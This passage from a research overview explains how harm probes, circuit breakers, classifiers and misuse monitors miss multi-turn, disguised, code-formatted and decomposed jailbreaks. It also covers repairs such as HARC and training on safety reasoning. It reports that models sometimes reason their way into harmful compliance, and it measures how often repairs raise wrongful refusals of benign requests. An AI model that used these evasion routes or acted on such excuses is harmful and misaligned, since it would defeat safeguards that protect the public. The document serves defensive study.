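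As the researchers included more of the conversation, the probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the exchange just before the last one. An answer about firearms was an exception, possibly because the training examples didn't cover that kind of harm well. With the full conversation included, the probes classified most of the answers' tokens as benign. When the researchers replaced the conversation with an open request for the same thing, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose considerably.

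This is a problem for the argument that circuit breakers should work regardless of the attack. The same harmful words had different representations depending on what came before them, so a defence trained on one representation could miss another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether the model trusted answers more when it had written them. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message hardly changed the readings, so the markers that identified earlier answers as the model's own made little difference. When they stopped the final answer from drawing on the earlier answers, the harmful share rose in some conversations, because the model's own words had made the final answer look more benign. In others the share barely changed, and the user's messages were probably the main reason the answer looked benign.

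The weakest part of this evidence is that the probes were trained only on single exchanges, so a long conversation might lower their readings whatever its subject. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have responded to some difference other than harm. A useful control would put an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the same harmful answer. If the reading fell just as much, length would be a better explanation than the model being deceived. Five conversations with two closely related models, all using one method of attack, are also a very small sample.

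These objections matter less for explaining why the circuit breakers failed. The probes separated the same two kinds of text used to train the circuit breakers, at a layer where the circuit breakers act. A benign reading there suggests that the answer didn't resemble the content that triggers the defence, whatever the model understood. It is much harder to say whether the model was deceived. The researchers didn't try steering the model back towards harm during the conversations, or show that the probes work on long ones, so the decision table used earlier would give a verdict of "undetermined".

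Google DeepMind's results also suggest that gradual attacks are harder to detect. Its selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that became malicious over several turns, about three times the rate for short attacks, even though the training data included conversations of this kind. It also wrongly flagged 11.48% of harmless multi-turn security conversations.

### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed probes that now protect user-facing versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets. Anthropic has published results from real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

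A linear probe uses the activations at every layer to score the exchange continuously while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Anthropic tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, where it ran on production traffic without affecting the answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

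The normal curves show why a second stage helps. A single probe with only 0.05% false alarms needs a threshold 3.29 standard deviations above the benign centre. With a separation of 3, it would catch only about 39% of harmful exchanges. At 5.5% false alarms it would catch about 92%, and the classifier could then clear most of the benign exchanges the probe flagged. But with a separation of 0.2, the probe would catch only about 8% even at the lower threshold. The rest would never reach the classifier, so even a very good second stage can't make up for a model that was deceived throughout the exchange.

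Real traffic shows how many users a system would inconvenience, but not how many attacks it misses, because nobody knows which exchanges were harmful. Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. That attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, but no attack worked on all eight.

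That is strong evidence that the combined system is hard to beat, though it doesn't show how much the probe contributed. The attackers also needed detailed answers about weapons, so the system could detect the subject while Claude was writing. A model deceived by the request may recognise the harm in its own answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the word puzzle. If users need only a series of ordinary scripts, the answers might never contain anything for the system to detect.

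Cunningham and colleagues judge each answer together with the conversation because some answers look harmless without the request. In an earlier comparison, a system that did this had 0.00885 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.01871 for one that judged requests and answers separately. The two systems guarded different Claude models and differed in other ways, so the added context may not explain the whole improvement.

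A probe can also become less reliable when the model's developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that benign updates can change the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while hardly affecting the AUROC. Suppose the probe's readings for harmful and harmless requests are 3 standard deviations apart on average, and an update lowers every reading by half a standard deviation. The probe still ranks requests equally well, but its hit rate at the original threshold falls from 75% to 57%. In the paper's tests, estimating the false-alarm rate from trusted harmless prompts detected most of the updates that damaged the probe, while checking the AUROC missed most of them.

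### How complicit cases escape

A defence keyed to a harm representation can fail even when the model initially represents a request as harmful. If the model reasons its way into helping, that representation may have weakened by the time it writes its answer. A probe that checks only the answer will then miss a case it could have caught during the reasoning. A circuit breaker has the same problem if the activations have moved away from those it learned to associate with harmful content.

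Checking every token doesn't fully solve this. Many probes average their scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd reading doesn't block an innocent user. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs with averages over 16 tokens. If a model represented harm only briefly, and the probe scored four tokens at 4 and the other twelve at −2, the average would be −0.5, and a probe with a threshold of 0 would not flag it.

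Using the highest score instead of an average catches brief signals but produces more false alarms on long texts. One Google DeepMind probe that used the highest score missed only 3.94% of the attacks rewritten as narratives, compared with 42.46% for the selected probe. But it flagged 43.97% of very long prompts made from ordinary coding requests, too many for it to be useful for blocking requests by itself.

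A defence can also fail because it reads activations at the end of the chat template, where they mostly reflect refusal rather than harm. In the invented readings for the weapon exercise, the harm score was 0.21 and the refusal score was −0.12. A defence with a threshold of 0.1 would block the exercise if it used the harm score but not the refusal score.

The kind of harm matters too. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, they worked well within that category, but their effect on other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the one used in training. Training on cybercrime protected less broadly than training on a wider category of harmful and illegal activities. Circuit breakers may therefore fail to stop a complicit model if the training examples didn't cover the kind of harm involved.

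A defence keyed to a harm representation also cannot catch a model that has learned to justify harm so readily that its harm reading never rises. Haralambiev's Fanatic may be such a model.

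## Choosing a repair for each failure

A complicit model has already recognised the harm, so its developer needs to make that recognition lead to a refusal. Repairing a deceived model means supplying information that it lacked or didn't use, so that it can recognise the harm.

### Tying refusal to recognised harm

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together. (The name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling.) Like Zhao and colleagues, they measure harm at the last token of the user's text and refusal at the last token of the chat template. At a few chosen layers, they calculate *p*(harm), the cosine similarity between the activations and the harm direction, and *p*(refuse), the same for the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training loss is

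*L*(harmful) = max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refuse))

with *m* set to 0.5. Suppose a complicit model has *p*(harm) = 0.6 and *p*(refuse) = −0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.6, so all the pressure is on the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, *p*(harm)) + max(0, *p*(refuse)), which discourages both signals.

The researchers apply the same losses to the model's reply, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens and directions built from replies. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

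The formula only adds two separate penalties, so it doesn't force refusal to depend on harm. The model may still learn the connection because the two signals occur together in training. The two directions did become much more alike in the trained layers.

Training uses losses on the reply because a model can recognise harm after it has started answering. When another language model had reworded a request, Llama-3.1-8B's harm reading was below zero at the end of the prompt but high again while it wrote the harmful answer. Such a model is deceived at first but becomes complicit as it answers, so it has another chance to refuse during the reply. These readings may slightly overstate the effect, since the researchers measured each kind of reply at the token where its signal peaked.

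| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Request presented as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average of the four attacks | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Safe XSTest questions refused | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
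| Harmless CoCoNot requests refused | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The attack figures that Chua and colleagues call success rates are average harmfulness scores from GPT-4o, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, so a score of 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2% of attacks worked.

Ordinary refusal training accounts for part of the improvement. On three of the attacks, training without the coupling losses cut Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method cut it to 0.120. The corresponding averages for Qwen were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. Coupling only at the prompt did as well as the full method on Llama and slightly better on Qwen (0.147), so the main reason to use both positions is that it leads to fewer wrongful refusals.

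Those gains disappeared in larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, and refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen-2.5-72B, the same rates rose from 0.4% to 3.5% and from 2.7% to 14.8%. The paper describes the new rates as close to the originals, which is hard to accept for the rise to 14.8%. Attack scores did fall sharply, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen.

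Anyone who can change the weights can also undo the repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed the repair's benefit, while circuit breakers remained partly effective up to about 400 examples.

### Adding examples of safety reasoning

Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by changing its training data. The model had learned to reason from 1,000 science and technology examples. They added 50 examples in which a model identifies the safety policy that a harmful request breaks and then refuses, and retrained from the same starting model. The share of unsafe answers on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science.

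Even after the training, the excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of the model's safe answers. Yong and Bach conclude that the model had become less compliant and was therefore less likely to act on its own excuses.

Consistent with this, three kinds of attack on the same harmful requests raised the share of unsafe responses from 4.9% to between 14.3% and 16.8%. If an excuse fails only because the repaired model is less inclined to help, anything that raises that inclination could make the excuse work again. A researcher could test this by steering the repaired model towards compliance in small steps. If it stops refusing mostly in runs where it has written an excuse, the old fault is still there.

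The 37% probably includes some good reasoning too. In the example Yong and Bach print, the user asks how to create a computer virus. The model considers explaining what such a virus is or discussing its history, notes that the user asked for instructions, and decides to refuse even if the user is only curious. A careful person might think the same way. Training the model never to write such sentences would also be risky, since it might learn to leave the excuse out of its trace and act on it anyway.

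### When there is no harm reading to pass on

Neither repair helps much when a model stays deceived throughout its answer. In the invented readings for the weapon exercise, the deceived model's harm score fell within the range of scores for benign exercises, so a repair that made the model refuse at that score would also make it refuse benign exercises.

The requests presented as code in the HARC experiments come close to this case. Before training, they produced little harm or refusal signal at the end of the prompt and only a moderate harm signal in the reply. After training, they still resembled harmless requests at both points. Chua and colleagues suggest that the loss has almost no effect on activations at right angles to its directions. That doesn't follow from the formula, because the cosine between an activation and a direction changes fastest when the two are at right angles. The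 training set contained none of the test prompts, so any improvement had to carry over from other requests, and it may have carried over poorly to disguises the model didn't recognise. The researchers call it an open problem when a model represents both the request and its own answer as benign.

If the request contains a cue that it is harmful, the developer can try to teach the model to notice it. Chua and colleagues propose including disguised requests when building the directions. The training examples should also include matched benign requests, or the model may learn to refuse any request laid out as code. Prompting the model to reflect on safety sometimes helps too.

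Training only on openly harmful requests doesn't seem to be enough. On the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak, Yong and Bach's repaired model still gave unsafe answers 19.7% of the time, four times its rate on StrongReject. A Llama model repaired the same way did so 24.6% of the time, and a comparison model trained on all of the roughly 1,000 safety examples was only slightly better, at 21.4%. The researchers didn't sort these failures into deceived and complicit, so some may come from models that recognized the harm behind the disguise.

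### Looking at earlier requests

When a single request contains no sign of a harmful purpose, the missing information may be in the user's other requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied *stateful* defences, which take earlier requests into account. The attacker splits a harmful programming task into pieces of code, asks for each piece separately, possibly from different accounts, and combines the answers outside the service. The researchers built 91 such tasks, which together need 365 pieces, and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces.

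If the service can link answers that go to the same person, it can allow the early ones and block the one that would complete the harmful task. An idealised defender with this information stopped every attack without blocking any benign requests.

The problem is much harder if the attacker uses a new account for each piece and benign users also arrive through new accounts that look the same. An attacker's request for a piece of code is then indistinguishable from a benign one, so a defender who blocks half of the attacker's requests for it must expect to block half of the benign ones too. For an attacker who tries each piece once, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

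attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

*B* is the expected number of benign requests that the defender blocks, and *D* is the smallest number it would have to block to stop every attack. In this collection *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of the benign requests. A defender that blocks only 1% of them (*B* of about 114) could at best reduce attack success to about 94%, even if it understood perfectly what every request provides.

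The trade-off is much better when benign users keep accounts that the service recognises. The service can then block requests for sensitive pieces from unfamiliar accounts, which could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of benign requests. But this works only if the attacker can't retry. With 1% of benign requests blocked, attack success rises to 37% if the attacker can try each piece twice, and to 92% with sixteen tries.

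A better harm probe can't get around the limit. The proof covers anything the service computes from the requests, including the model's activations, because the results would be the same whether or not someone later combined the answers.

Real defences did worse than the ideal one. The best defence that stayed within the researchers' limits on blocking benign users still let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. However, the tasks were synthetic and the researchers chose how to distribute benign requests among accounts, so the figures of 0.8% and 17.5% show how much the result depends on account structure. A real service could fall anywhere between them.

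Sun and colleagues recommend measures that add information or make attacks more expensive, such as reliable identity checks, payment, a cost for opening new accounts, or restrictions on the tools that can use the answers. These all make the service less private or less convenient for legitimate users. Some attacks leave evidence even without these measures. In DecompBench, for example, an agent may find files from an earlier part of the task.

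### How early a monitor reacts

A monitor that sees the whole conversation can still flag harm too early or too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures this with a *harm window*. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

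In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after it had sent the data.

The researchers tested monitors on 582 conversations in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, along with benign counterparts. These are results for monitors based on Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of the benign conversations:

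| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that another step extracted | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Nearly all of the gap between the columns comes from flags that were too early. An early flag isn't always a fault. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 20 came after some harmful content had appeared, and a service that guards against severe harm may prefer to stop there. But an early flag may also mean that the monitor reacted to an alarming topic. The window's edges are also uncertain. Language models chose where it opens, and they picked the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations they labelled twice.

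For a deceived model, the harm window shows whether an outside monitor can supply the missing recognition in time to prevent the harm.

### Checking the repair

After a repair, the researcher should rerun the original test cases with the same settings and number of runs, and classify the harmful answers again. The report should give deceived answers, complicit answers and refusals of matched benign requests separately. Suppose there are 100 disguised requests and 100 matched benign ones, each run ten times, with these invented results:

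| Result | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Complicit answers | 280 | 80 |
| Deceived answers | 100 | 100 |
| Undetermined harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| All harmful answers to disguised requests | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Refusals of matched benign requests | 30 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

The failure rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, but another round of the same training would leave at least 100 harmful answers even if it removed every remaining complicit one. Attackers would also learn which disguises still work, so the failure rate in use could rise again without any change to the model. The developer now needs training examples that teach the model to spot the missed cues, or a monitor that spots them, though the failure rate alone would not show this.

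Each category should be counted as a share of all runs on disguised requests. As a share of harmful answers, those in which the model was deceived have risen from 25% to 50%, so the repair appears to have made the model easier to deceive.

Even if the total stays at 100 deceived answers, individual answers may have changed. The repair might have fixed ten deceived answers while ten complicit ones became deceived, perhaps because the model learned not to recognise harm that would require it to refuse. Comparing the results request by request would show these changes. The test should also include some disguises missing from the repair's training data, since the model may have learned to recognise only the familiar ones.

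Wrongful refusals of the matched benign requests have risen from 3% to 5%. These requests are unusually close to harmful ones, so the increase would probably be smaller for ordinary users, but people who work on sensitive subjects would notice it.

The old probe may no longer work after the repair. HARC makes the harm and refusal directions more alike in the layers it trains (25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B), so a harm reading from those layers may now partly measure refusal. The researcher should rebuild the directions from the repaired model, check again that they separate harm from refusal, and consider reading from earlier layers, where the angle between the directions hardly changed.

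Automated monitors can also misjudge a repaired model. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of harmful conversations so that the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. A researcher who counted every flag as a failure would greatly underestimate a repair that produced more refusals.
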